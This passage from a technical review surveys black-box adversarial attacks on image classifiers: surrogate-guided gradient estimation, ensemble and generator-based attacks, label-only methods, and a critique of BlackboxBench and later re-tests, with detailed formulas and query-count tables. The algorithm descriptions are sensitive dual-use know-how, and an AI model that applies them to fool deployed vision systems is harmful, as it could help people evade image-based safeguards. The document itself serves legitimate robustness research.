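*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) derives this result and shows that the squared cosine is the right measure because the improvement guaranteed by a well-chosen step is proportional to it.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, the squared cosine is 0.01, and an estimate from random directions needs q = 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,505 directions, to match it. Each direction takes one query, so the surrogate saves about 1,505 queries at every step of an iterative attack, since each step needs a new gradient.

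The calculation assumes that the loss is smooth near the image and that the scores are precise enough to measure the slope over a tiny step. It also assumes that the random directions spread over every pixel value, which overstates the surrogate's advantage because Bandits and QEBA search much smaller spaces. If the directions come from coarse images of 50 by 50 pixels (7,500 values), and half of the gradient's squared length lies in that space, each direction captures 0.5/7,500 of the total. The same surrogate is then equivalent to only 150 directions.

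An attacker can also measure the slope along the surrogate's gradient and add q random directions perpendicular to it. If α is the surrogate's cosine with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine becomes

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{q}{d-1}\,(1-\alpha^2).$$

With α = 0.1, adding 50 random directions raises the typical cosine only from 0.100 to 0.102. With α = 0.01, the typical cosine is 0.021, barely above the 0.018 that random directions reach alone. A useless surrogate wastes one query per gradient, and any surrogate with a cosine above 1/√d, here 0.0026, justifies that query. A negative cosine is as useful as a positive one, because the attacker can tell from the measured slope which way to go.

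### PRGF

The prior-guided random gradient-free method (PRGF) does not measure the surrogate's direction separately. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, instead tilt every random direction towards it:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,\xi_i.$$

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and ξ_i is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. The attacker measures the target's slope along each u_i and averages the u_i, weighted by those slopes.

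α, q and d determine the best λ. When α² is at most 1/(d + 2q − 2), the surrogate does not help and λ is 0. When α² is at least (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2), λ is 1, and the attack uses the surrogate's gradient without making the q queries. For a 224 by 224 image and q = 50, the upper threshold corresponds to a cosine of only 0.026.

The attacker doesn't know α, so PRGF estimates it by dividing the target's slope along v by the length of the target's gradient. Measuring the slope takes one query. PRGF estimates the length from slopes along 10 random directions and updates that estimate every 10 steps. On Inception-v3, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient fell as the attack went on, and so did λ.

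Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The ℓ2 budget was √(0.001d), where d is the input dimension. This is about 12 for 224 by 224 pixel images and 16 for 299 by 299, several times the usual 3. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the average number of queries (AQN).

| Directions | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
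|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| Random, with surrogate | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Coarse | 99.1%, 910 | 100%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| Coarse, with surrogate | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

The success rates are close enough to compare the query counts directly. The surrogate reduces queries by 43% to 61% when the random directions cover the whole image, but by 29% to 46% when they come from a coarse grid, as expected from the arithmetic. The reduction is largest on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. The choice of λ also matters, since fixing it at 0.5 on Inception-v3 took 1,119 queries, not many fewer than without a surrogate.

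PRGF can also do worse than an attack that uses no surrogate. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019), it fooled one small MNIST network on 39.9% of images, compared with 90.3% for NES without a surrogate. Huang and Zhang argue that a gradient holds only local information, which can mislead the attack. The result above, that a useless surrogate wastes one query, applies to the separate measurement in Cheng and colleagues' 2021 paper. PRGF instead relies on a rough estimate of α, and if that estimate is too high, it follows a bad gradient without checking it.

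### Subspace Attack

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) uses several surrogates and searches only in directions given by their gradients. It takes its search procedure from Bandits but replaces the random changes to the gradient estimate with the gradient of a randomly chosen surrogate, recomputed at the current image.

The gradients of a few surrogates span only a few directions, and the target's gradient may lie mostly outside that span. Adding random directions did not help much. Yan and colleagues instead switched off random units and blocks of layers in the surrogate before computing each gradient, so that each gradient came from a slightly different network.

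On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack failed on 0.3% of images against a wide residual network and averaged 392 queries, with a median of 60. Bandits failed on 1.2% and averaged 713. The surrogates were AlexNet and several VGG networks, all much older designs than the target. The results on ImageNet at ε = 0.05, with ResNets as surrogates, were as follows.

| Target | Bandits, failures | Bandits, AQN | Subspace Attack, failures | Subspace Attack, AQN |
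|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 4.2% | 887 | 1.1% | 462 |
| PNASNet | 12.1% | 1,437 | 4.2% | 680 |
| SENet | 6.4% | 1,055 | 1.9% | 456 |

Yan and colleagues report that the gains persist when the surrogates are trained on a small dataset that shares no images with the target's training data. However, these gains are relative to Bandits. Square Attack, from the same year, uses no surrogate and averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3 at the same ε.

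### BASES

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, stopped estimating the target's gradient altogether. Their attack, BASES, sends the target finished transfer attacks and uses the answers to adjust the ensemble that produced them. For N surrogates with losses L_i and weights w_i, the attacker runs PGD on

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L_i(x+\delta), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

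The first query uses equal weights for all surrogates. If it fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, raises its weight slightly in one copy of the weights and lowers it in another, and rescales each copy to sum to 1. PGD then produces a new image for each copy. The attacker queries both images, keeps whichever brings the target model closer to the wrong label, and moves on to the next surrogate.

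BASES searches over one weight per surrogate model instead of 150,528 pixel values. It was tested with 20 surrogates against VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. Targeted attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images with an average of about 3 queries, and untargeted attacks succeeded on more than 99% with 1 or 2. Cai and colleagues report that BASES needs at least 30 times fewer queries than earlier methods.

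Three queries cover the initial attempt and a single adjustment to one weight. The untargeted attack usually ends at the first query, which is an ordinary ensemble transfer attack followed by a check. Much of the success of BASES is therefore due to its 20 surrogates, which came from the same public library of ImageNet classifiers as the targets. Each query also requires a full PGD run through the ensemble, which adds computation. If no weighting of these surrogates fools the target, further queries cannot help, because BASES can only search perturbations that the ensemble can produce.

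### Learning where adversarial perturbations lie

A trained generator can transfer more information from the surrogate than a gradient at one point can. Huang and Zhang's TREMBA trains an encoder that compresses the image to a short code z and a decoder that turns z into a perturbation that fools the surrogate. Against a new target, the attacker uses NES to search over z, so every query tests the kind of perturbation that worked on the surrogate. TREMBA succeeded on 92.6% of images against the MNIST network on which PRGF failed.

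CG-Attack learns a whole distribution of perturbations for each image. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, used a conditional flow model, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into samples from a complicated distribution:

$$\delta = g_{\phi}(\mu + \sigma \odot z,\; x), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

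The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training g involved sampling random perturbations within the budget, measuring the surrogates' margin on each, and fitting the model so that perturbations with a lower margin became more probable. This avoids running thousands of attacks to collect training examples.

The attack transfers only the mapping φ to the target, assuming that different classifiers need similar mappings. It fits the mean μ and the spread σ afresh for every image. An evolution strategy draws a group of perturbations, queries the target with each, and shifts the Gaussian towards those with the lowest margin. The attack searches among low-frequency wave patterns.

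Feng and colleagues attacked four networks on each dataset, using the other three as surrogates for each one. The perturbation budgets were 0.03125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. CG-Attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images with averages of 30 to 82 queries, and on 97.3% to 100% of ImageNet images with averages of 77 to 210. Its median on CIFAR-10 was one query, so the first sample was usually enough. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 towards the class "airplane", it succeeded on at least 98.8% of images with averages of 651 to 861 queries, while PRGF succeeded on 50.3% to 77.1%. The ImageNet images came from only 10 classes, so those results are weaker evidence of how the attack performs on the other 990.

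*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) describes a later framework, the meta conditional generator (MCG), which can be combined with existing query attacks. The attacker first trains the generator on many separate attack tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly. Against a new target, the generator's first sample serves as a transfer attack. If that fails, the attacker runs a query-based attack and uses the results to update the generator, which shifts its distribution towards perturbations that suit this target. CG-Attack, by contrast, keeps its mapping fixed after learning it from the surrogates.

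According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), DifAttack trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that make an image adversarial from those that determine what it looks like. The queries then change only the adversarial features.

### Surrogates that never saw the target's data

Feng and colleagues also tested weaker surrogates on CIFAR-10. In one test, they trained the surrogates on half of each class's images and the targets on the other half. In another, they trained the surrogates and the targets on sets of classes with none in common. In the table, each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries, the limit, and the results are averages over the four targets. SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, is a baseline.

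| Attack | CIFAR-10, same data | CIFAR-10, different images | CIFAR-10, different classes | ImageNet, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 55 | 167 | 254 | 238 |
| TREMBA | 502 | 876 | 899 | 467 |
| PRGF | 462 | 919 | 889 | 797 |
| SignHunter | 419 | 194 | 204 | 274 |

The targets differ between columns, so only attacks within a column are comparable. With shared data, CG-Attack needed less than a seventh of SignHunter's queries on CIFAR-10. It kept a small lead with different images but fell behind with different classes. In that last setting, its successful attacks still used fewer queries, averaging 104 to 137 compared with SignHunter's 138 to 166, but it failed on 1.35% of images, compared with 0.55% for SignHunter.

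Feng and colleagues conclude that differences between the surrogate's and the target's training data do not significantly weaken CG-Attack. Its success rate hardly changed when the data differed, but it lost its advantage over SignHunter, which uses no surrogate. PRGF and TREMBA performed worse than SignHunter even when their surrogates were trained on the target's own training data.

### Surrogates when the target returns only a label

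A good surrogate should help a label-only attacker even more, because each random direction then gives only the sign of the slope. By the formula for signs, matching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 2,360 random directions instead of 1,505.

A surrogate can improve an attack's starting point. CISA, the customized iteration and sampling attack, first uses a surrogate to find an image that the target mislabels. It then shrinks the perturbation by random sampling, adjusting the noise pixel by pixel. SQBA (2024) combines a surrogate's gradients with HSJA's estimate of the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. In DEAL, which Yuan and colleagues mention, the attacker trains a model of the decision boundary offline instead of borrowing a classifier.

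Ray search needs a different kind of prior, because it minimises the distance r(θ) to the boundary and not a loss. The surrogate has its own distance r̂(θ), but binary search finds it, and the attacker can't differentiate a binary search. Prior-OPT (2025) gets around this with the surrogate's margin h(θ, λ) at distance λ along the ray. At the boundary the margin is zero, so h(θ, r̂(θ)) = 0, and differentiating both sides gives

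$$\nabla \hat r(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta h(\theta,\lambda_0)}{\partial h/\partial \lambda}, \qquad \lambda_0 = \hat r(\theta).$$

The denominator is a single number. The attacker therefore gets the direction of the gradient by holding the distance fixed and differentiating the margin.

Prior-OPT combines the surrogates' directions with random ones perpendicular to them. It uses a binary search to measure the change in distance along each surrogate direction, and one query to find the sign of the change along each random direction. PARS-OPT, the surrogate-assisted version of ARS-OPT by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to this estimate.

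The next table gives the mean ℓ2 distance left after untargeted attacks on ImageNet. For Inception-v4, the first surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 and the second was Xception. For the Swin Transformer, the first was ResNet-50 and the second was ConViT.

| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
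| SQBA | One | 19.0 | 7.4 | 20.4 | 7.6 |
| Prior-OPT | One | 18.1 | 4.0 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Prior-OPT | Two | 13.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| PARS-OPT | One | 14.0 | 3.8 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| ARS-OPT-S | None | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |

PARS-OPT with two surrogates gives the best results throughout, and its lead is widest at 2,000 queries. Results depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Against Swin, PARS-OPT with only a ResNet-50 does worse at both query limits than ARS-OPT-S, which has no surrogate but searches a smaller space. Adding ConViT, a transformer like the target, more than halves the distance at 2,000 queries. SQBA is the best one-surrogate attack on Swin at 2,000 queries but improves slowly after that.

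In targeted attacks, the ranking reverses once the budget is large. On Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, PARS-OPT with two surrogates leaves a distance of 43.9, compared with 59.2 for ARS-OPT-S. After 20,000 queries, PARS-OPT is at 12.3 and ARS-OPT-S at 7.4. Xu and colleagues credit ARS-OPT-S's momentum with avoiding local minima, but PARS-OPT has the same momentum. When they also gave PARS-OPT the smaller search space that ARS-OPT-S uses, it reached 7.8 with one surrogate and 8.3 with two, so the surrogates gave no benefit by then.

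Xu and colleagues also used two ImageNet surrogates, ResNet-50 and ConViT, to attack CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the ℓ2 distance fell below √(0.001d), about 12. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT without a surrogate had succeeded on 30.7% of images, PARS-OPT with ResNet-50 on 65.8%, and PARS-OPT with both surrogates on 78.8%. Surrogates can evidently help even when the target was trained on quite different data. The CLIP test did not include ARS-OPT-S, so it is unknown how much of the gain a smaller search space would have produced without surrogates.

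## One benchmark for every category: BlackboxBench

Most of the success rates and query counts cited so far come from the attacks' own inventors, who chose the target models, the budgets and the attacks used for comparison. BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, runs attacks from every category with the same code on the same images, so its results can be used to check some of those claims.

### The design

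The benchmark includes 16 score-based, 13 decision-based and 30 transfer attacks from 2017 to 2023. It has no separate category for surrogate-assisted query attacks. Of these, it lists MCG, PRGF, CG-Attack, BASES and Subspace Attack as score-based, in the "combination" group, and CISA as decision-based, in the gradient estimation group.

BlackboxBench breaks every attack into interchangeable steps. A query attack chooses a starting image, queries the target, proposes a change and decides whether to keep it. A transfer attack transforms the image, computes a gradient on the surrogate, turns the gradient into a direction and takes a step. Two attacks therefore run different code only where their methods differ. For settings such as step sizes, Zheng and colleagues used the values from each attack's original paper and searched for reasonable ones when the paper gave none. This gives a small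 advantage to attacks whose inventors had already tuned them for the benchmark's networks.

Both datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, have four settings: untargeted or targeted, under ℓ∞ or ℓ2. An evaluation is one run of one attack against one target model in one setting. Of the 14,950 evaluations, 988 are of score-based attacks, 630 of decision-based attacks and 13,332 of transfer attacks. The transfer total is large because the benchmark computes each attack on several surrogates and tests it on up to 17 targets. Most attacks ran under both norms, including some designed for only one, for which a poor result under the other norm is weak evidence against the attack.

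The published overview uses only a small part of BlackboxBench. It covers ImageNet alone, with ResNet-50 as the target of every query attack and the surrogate for most transfer attacks.

### Progress by year and the leading attacks

Decision-based attacks improved in both success rate and query efficiency from 2017 to 2022. Zheng and colleagues found that most score-based attacks from before 2022 improved only one of these measures, and they credit the change in 2022 to new combination attacks.

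Combining a surrogate with queries is older than that, since PRGF and Subspace Attack both appeared in 2019. On CIFAR-10, there was also little room left to improve the success rate. In the BlackboxBench leaderboard for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, NES (2018) succeeds on 99.8% of images with an average of 395 queries. SignHunter (2019) reaches 100% with 152 queries and without a surrogate.

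Transfer attacks also generally became stronger over the seven years, but DI-FGSM, from 2019, still beats several later methods. The next table lists the strongest attack in each group on ImageNet.

| Category | Group | Leading attack |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-based | Gradient estimation | CISA, also first overall |
| Decision-based | Random search | RayS |
| Score-based | Combination | MCG, also first overall, with PRGF close behind |
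| Score-based | Random search | Square Attack |
| Score-based | Gradient estimation | SignHunter |
| Transfer | Input transformation | SIA, also first overall when untargeted |
| Transfer | Optimisation | PGN under ℓ∞; variance tuning (untargeted) and NI-FGSM (targeted) under ℓ2 |
| Transfer | Intermediate features | NAA |
| Transfer | Surrogate models | Bayesian attack, also first overall when targeted; DRA for untargeted ℓ∞ |

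NI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of the momentum. SIA and the Bayesian attack are well ahead of the other transfer attacks in all four settings. One leads in untargeted attacks and the other in targeted attacks, but the difference between them is marginal.

### Score-based attacks in exact figures

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows how well the ImageNet ranking holds on another dataset. The following results are for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on a ResNet-50. The last column counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries, the maximum allowed.

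| Attack | Surrogate | ASR | AQN | MQN | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | Yes | 100% | 38 | 1 | 38 |
| SignHunter | No | 100% | 152 | 68 | 152 |
| PPBA | No | 99.1% | 65 | 16 | 154 |
| CG-Attack | Yes | 100% | 178 | 1 | 178 |
| Square Attack | No | 98.6% | 79 | 26 | 217 |
| PRGF | Yes | 100% | 244 | 1 | 244 |
| Bandits | No | 98.8% | 156 | 63 | 274 |
| BASES | Yes | 100% | 299 | 38 | 299 |
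| Parsimonious | No | 100% | 380 | 183 | 380 |
| NES | No | 99.8% | 395 | 190 | 414 |
| Subspace Attack | Yes | 99.4% | 514 | 298 | 571 |

In this test, the combination group leads only because of MCG, which is far ahead. The other four surrogate-assisted attacks all need more queries than SignHunter, which uses no surrogate.

CG-Attack also trails SignHunter on the three other ordinary networks in the leaderboard. CG-Attack's inventors, Feng and colleagues, had reported a more than sevenfold advantage over SignHunter on CIFAR-10. The two tests used different networks, so both results may be correct, but an advantage that disappears on other networks is a weak basis for ranking the two attacks.

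PPBA is a random search restricted to low-frequency patterns. On small images, it beats Square Attack on all four ordinary networks and in all four settings when failed attacks are counted. Square Attack leads the random-search group on ImageNet, but the case for using it as the reference method for attacks without a surrogate is weaker on small images.

The targeted ℓ∞ results are a better test of what a surrogate contributes, because the BlackboxBench leaderboard lists Square Attack both alone and combined with MCG, which adds a surrogate-trained generator to the same search. Adding the generator cut the average number of queries from 605 to 158 on ResNet-50, from 488 to 143 on VGG-19, and from 585 to 131 on DenseNet-121, a reduction of 71% to 78%. All of these attacks succeeded on every image. The surrogates and targets shared their training data, which favours the generator.

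### Label-only attacks in exact figures

The same leaderboard lists these average query counts for decision-based attacks on ResNet-50, with success rates in brackets. A dash means the leaderboard has no entry for that norm.

| Attack | Surrogate | Untargeted ℓ∞ | Untargeted ℓ2 | Targeted ℓ∞ | Targeted ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Yes | 1,033 (100%) | 256 (100%) | 1,866 (100%) | 3,876 (92%) |
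| SFA | No | 203 (100%) | – | 2,083 (100%) | – |
| RayS | No | 512 (100%) | – | 1,982 (100%) | – |
| Triangle Attack | No | – | 487 (100%) | – | 4,268 (92%) |
| QEBA | No | 1,332 (100%) | 1,093 (100%) | 2,134 (100%) | 8,774 (91%) |
| HSJA | No | 1,906 (91%) | 2,692 (90%) | 3,890 (88%) | 21,346 (74%) |

CISA leads in three settings but not in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, where SFA (the sign flip attack) needs about a fifth as many queries and RayS about half as many. SFA flips the signs of randomly chosen values in the perturbation. Like RayS, it searches the corners of the ℓ∞ budget, an approach that had already done well under that norm in tests by Liu and colleagues. In Zheng and colleagues' plot of queries per image for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, the random searches as a group needed fewer queries than the gradient-estimation attacks, which include CISA.

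CISA has its clearest lead in untargeted ℓ2 attacks, where it needs about half as many queries as the Triangle Attack, a geometric method. In targeted attacks, it needs only 9% fewer, so an attacker without a surrogate would lose little by using the Triangle Attack.

The leaderboard also contains some evident errors. In targeted ℓ2 attacks on DenseNet-121, it gives the Evolutionary Attack, an early random search, an average of 126,788 queries, above the 100,000-query limit. The Evolutionary Attack's ResNet-50 entry in the same setting is 12,381.3 queries at a 22% success rate, identical to Sign-OPT's entry for targeted ℓ∞ attacks. Neither attack is near the top, so the errors do not affect the leaders, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in these tables.

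### Transfer attacks and their combinations

The next results are success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over both norms and seven target networks. They exclude the surrogate itself and one adversarially trained network, both of which the BlackboxBench leaderboard includes in its own averages.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 69% | 21% |
| MI-FGSM | 73% | 27% |
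| DI-FGSM | 84% | 47% |
| MI-FGSM with DI-FGSM | 86% | 63% |
| LGV | 98% | 90% |
| Bayesian attack | 98% | 90% |

On CIFAR-10, LGV and the Bayesian attack, which both tune the surrogate's weights, are tied. They improve on I-FGSM by 29 points in untargeted attacks and 69 in targeted ones. Zheng and colleagues found that tuning the surrogate also greatly narrows the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks on ImageNet. They consider it the most promising approach to transfer attacks, though fine-tuning takes extra computation. SIA nearly ties with the Bayesian attack on ImageNet but is missing from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

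The table also shows the benefit of combining attacks. In targeted attacks, momentum adds 6 points to I-FGSM but 16 to DI-FGSM. Zheng and colleagues studied such combinations more systematically on ImageNet, testing all 98 compatible pairs of 15 transfer attacks in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. Most pairs did better than either attack alone, and the pairs that included SIA averaged 75.1%. The best pair was SIA with a logit ensemble, at 78.5%, followed by SIA with CWA, at 77.1%.

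SIA worked best when combined with ensemble methods, which is surprising because LGV and the Bayesian attack are among the strongest methods individually. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SIA's heavily altered images suit fully trained networks better than the variants that LGV and the Bayesian attack sample around one surrogate.

The way the averages are calculated may also explain it, because each covers 17 target models, including any that served as surrogates. Most attacks use one surrogate, ResNet-50. The ensembles use five (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16), all of which are among the targets. If SIA with the logit ensemble fooled those five every time, they would contribute 29 of its 78.5 points, and its success rate on the other 12 targets would be about 70%. A pair with one surrogate gains at most 6 points in this way. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish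 that ensembles are SIA's best partners against networks the attacker has never used. Testing this would require averages over only the 12 targets that no attack used as a surrogate.

### Perturbation size and number of iterations

All attacks succeed more often with a larger ε, but ε can also change their ranking. Zheng and colleagues varied it from 1/255 to 32/255 for score-based attacks. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack on all of them, so tests at that ε hardly distinguish between methods. At 1/255, the best success rate was 31%, reached by both MCG and Square Attack, while the Parsimonious attack reached 27%. Zheng and colleagues state that attacks with a surrogate do better at every ε, but their results at 1/255 show no advantage over Square Attack.

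BlackboxBench tested transfer attacks with ε from 0.01 to 0.08. Success rates rose at a similar pace for most methods, but FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA were much more sensitive to ε. They were among the strongest at large budgets but lost more than the others at small ones. All four try to change what the image appears to show, which requires visible changes. In one example at a small ε, LGV changed a network's label for a photograph of a dam to "groyne", a similar structure, while the network still recognised the dam in the images from the other four methods. As ε rose to 0.12, the network labelled IAA's image "jellyfish" and then "bubble", and bubble-like patterns appeared in it.

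Results at the popular transfer budget of 16/255 may therefore favour these methods over ones that would do better at 8/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues had also argued that large perturbations can succeed by spoiling the image's content, and the dam photograph shows how.

More iterations on the surrogate do not always help either. Most transfer attacks came close to their best results after 50 iterations and then levelled off, but MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, CWA and several other momentum methods did best at 10 and got worse with more. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the accumulation of old gradients. With a decay factor of 1, MI-FGSM weights all past gradients equally, so the newest accounts for a tenth of the total after 10 iterations but only a fiftieth after 50, which makes the attack slow to correct its direction.

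Smaller steps solved most of the problem for MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, and resetting the momentum to zero every few iterations did the same for CWA. With these changes, 50 iterations matched or beat the original 10. Comparing all transfer attacks at 50 or more iterations with their default settings will therefore make the momentum methods look weaker than they are.

### Hard images and resistant networks

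On some ImageNet images, the query attacks all failed or all needed unusually many queries. Zheng and colleagues plotted ResNet-50's decision regions around these hard images and around easy ones. The hard images lay far from any boundary, whereas the easy ones lay close to boundaries with several other classes. Each plot shows a flat slice through a space of about 150,000 dimensions, so a boundary that looks distant may be much closer in another direction. White-box attacks could fool the network on images where NES failed, so for at least some hard images an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget but the query attack can't find it.

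BlackboxBench measured each network's resistance to untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. A higher ratio indicates greater resistance. For most attacks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 was at least as resistant as the two newer networks against some attacks, including Bandits and Sign-OPT.

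The ratio can mislead for the same reason AQN can. For example, an attack might succeed on 60% of images with 200 queries against one network and on 95% with 832 queries against another. The ratios would be 333 and 876, so the second network would look more resistant even though the attack fools it far more often. This probably doesn't undermine the main finding, since attacks on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 tended to need more queries and also succeed less often.

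Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, noting that the newer networks' decision regions are larger and less fragmented. Accuracy may also explain it, if clean images lie further from a more accurate network's decision boundaries. ViT-B/16 labels 81% of clean validation images correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50 and 74% for VGG-19. The published rankings use ResNet-50, one of the easier targets, so the query counts behind them are probably too low for newer networks.

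Zheng and colleagues also resized ImageNet images to widths between 32 and 400 pixels, and every type of attack did worse on the small ones. This agrees with the linear argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny changes add up, because a smaller image has fewer values to change.

The success of a transfer attack depends more on how the surrogate and target are related than on the target's own resistance. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 pairings of 12 networks, three each from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families. Attacks transferred fairly well within every family. Between families, transfer depended only partly on whether the networks used convolution or attention. ConvNeXts, which are convolutional like ResNets, were the best surrogates from another family for attacking ResNets. But many adversarial examples also fooled both ConvNeXts and Swins, which are transformers.

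BlackboxBench proposed a better predictor of transfer rates, adversarial divergence. Using the same technique as CG-Attack, it modeled the distribution of perturbations that fool each network, given the clean image. It then measured the difference between two networks' distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pairs with a low divergence had high transfer rates. An attacker could use this measure to choose an ensemble of surrogates that differ from one another. Choosing the surrogate most like the target is harder, because learning the target's distribution takes queries, which a pure transfer attacker can't make.

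### How far the rankings apply

The benchmark is most reliable for comparing attacks that use the same information. RayS and HSJA both use only labels, and Square Attack and SignHunter both use only scores, so testing them with the same code and images gives a fair comparison within each pair. The overall rankings are harder to interpret because they compare attacks that use different information, such as MCG with Square Attack and CISA with RayS. An attacker without a suitable surrogate cannot use MCG, even if it needs fewer queries than Square Attack.

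Training surrogates and targets on the same data makes this problem worse. In tests by Feng and colleagues, CG-Attack lost its advantage over SignHunter when its surrogates were trained on different classes. BlackboxBench has no comparable test, so it is unknown how much of MCG's query reduction would remain.

*TransferBench*, a benchmark from 2025, also suggests that the choice of surrogates and targets affects the result. It tests ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with more difficult pairings of surrogates and targets. Existing methods did not generalise to the harder settings. Using queries to refine an ensemble attack, as BASES does, gave little or no benefit over baselines without this refinement. By contrast, BASES is among the strongest score-based attacks in the ImageNet tests by Zheng and colleagues.

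Success rates and query counts also don't measure computation on the attacker's own computer. Suya and colleagues argue that evaluations should account for local running time. This could change the ranking here, since BASES needs far more local computation per query than Square Attack.

The benchmark is not fully independent of the attacks it ranks. Baoyuan Wu, who directs the laboratory that built it, co-authored CG-Attack, SFA and the Evolutionary Attack, according to the publication list by Zheng and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, CG-Attack performed modestly and the Evolutionary Attack poorly, so these results show no sign that his co-authorship influenced the tests.

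A more serious limitation is BlackboxBench's poor coverage of new attacks. An early version by Zheng and colleagues had 15 query attacks and no transfer attacks, and the collection later grew to 59. The developers promise continuous updates on the project's home page, but in December 2025 it still listed the same 59. In May 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard contained no attack from after 2023. It therefore has no results for DPAttack, ARS-OPT or GuidedRay among label-only attacks, or for L2T, OPS or RaPA among transfer attacks. SIA's first place on ImageNet is out of date, since L2T and OPS both beat it by about 30 points on transformers in tests by Liang and colleagues.

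## Independent re-tests of claimed progress

Besides the developers of BlackboxBench, several groups have re-run published attacks to check how much of the reported progress is real. A new attack may beat an older one because its idea is better, or because its inventors ran the older attack in a weak form, gave a surrogate model only to the new attack, or let the new attack compute many more gradients.

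### Transfer attacks with the same settings

Wang, Ge and colleagues published the largest of these re-tests in February 2026. They sorted more than 100 transfer attacks into six categories and ran them on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images. The surrogate was usually a ResNet-50, and the ℓ∞ budget was always 16/255. Untargeted attacks ran for 10 iterations. The targets were the ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended models.

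The published averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. If A is the published average and s is the success rate on the surrogate, the average over the other 12 models is

$$A' = \frac{13A - s}{12}.$$

The table gives results for some gradient-based attacks, which change how the attacker computes or accumulates gradients. For GRA, A is 67.9% and s is 97.5%, so A′ is 65.4%.

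| Attack | All 13 models | Without the surrogate | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Variance tuning | 52.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| GRA | 67.9% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 81.6% |

MEF (maximin expected flatness) looks for an image whose neighbours all have a high loss. It succeeds against transformers more than three times as often as MI-FGSM does, so the category as a whole has clearly progressed.

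Many individual methods have not contributed to that progress. Three attacks newer than MI-FGSM average less than its 38.3%, and a fourth ties with it. This alone is weak evidence against them, because two of the three modify plain I-FGSM without adding momentum. Both beat I-FGSM, so they might still help an attack that already uses momentum. Variance tuning, from 2021, is a fairer comparison for the newer methods. The re-test lists attacks in roughly chronological order, and 10 of the 21 listed after variance tuning have a lower average than it does.

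The same thing happened with input transformations. DEM, a 2020 attack that averages gradients over copies of the image resized by different factors, scores 68.1%. Of the 15 methods listed after it, seven do better, seven do worse and one ties. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Several papers had compared their input transformations with gradient-based attacks, which are often weaker, and left out the strongest earlier transformations.

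### The leaders in the other categories

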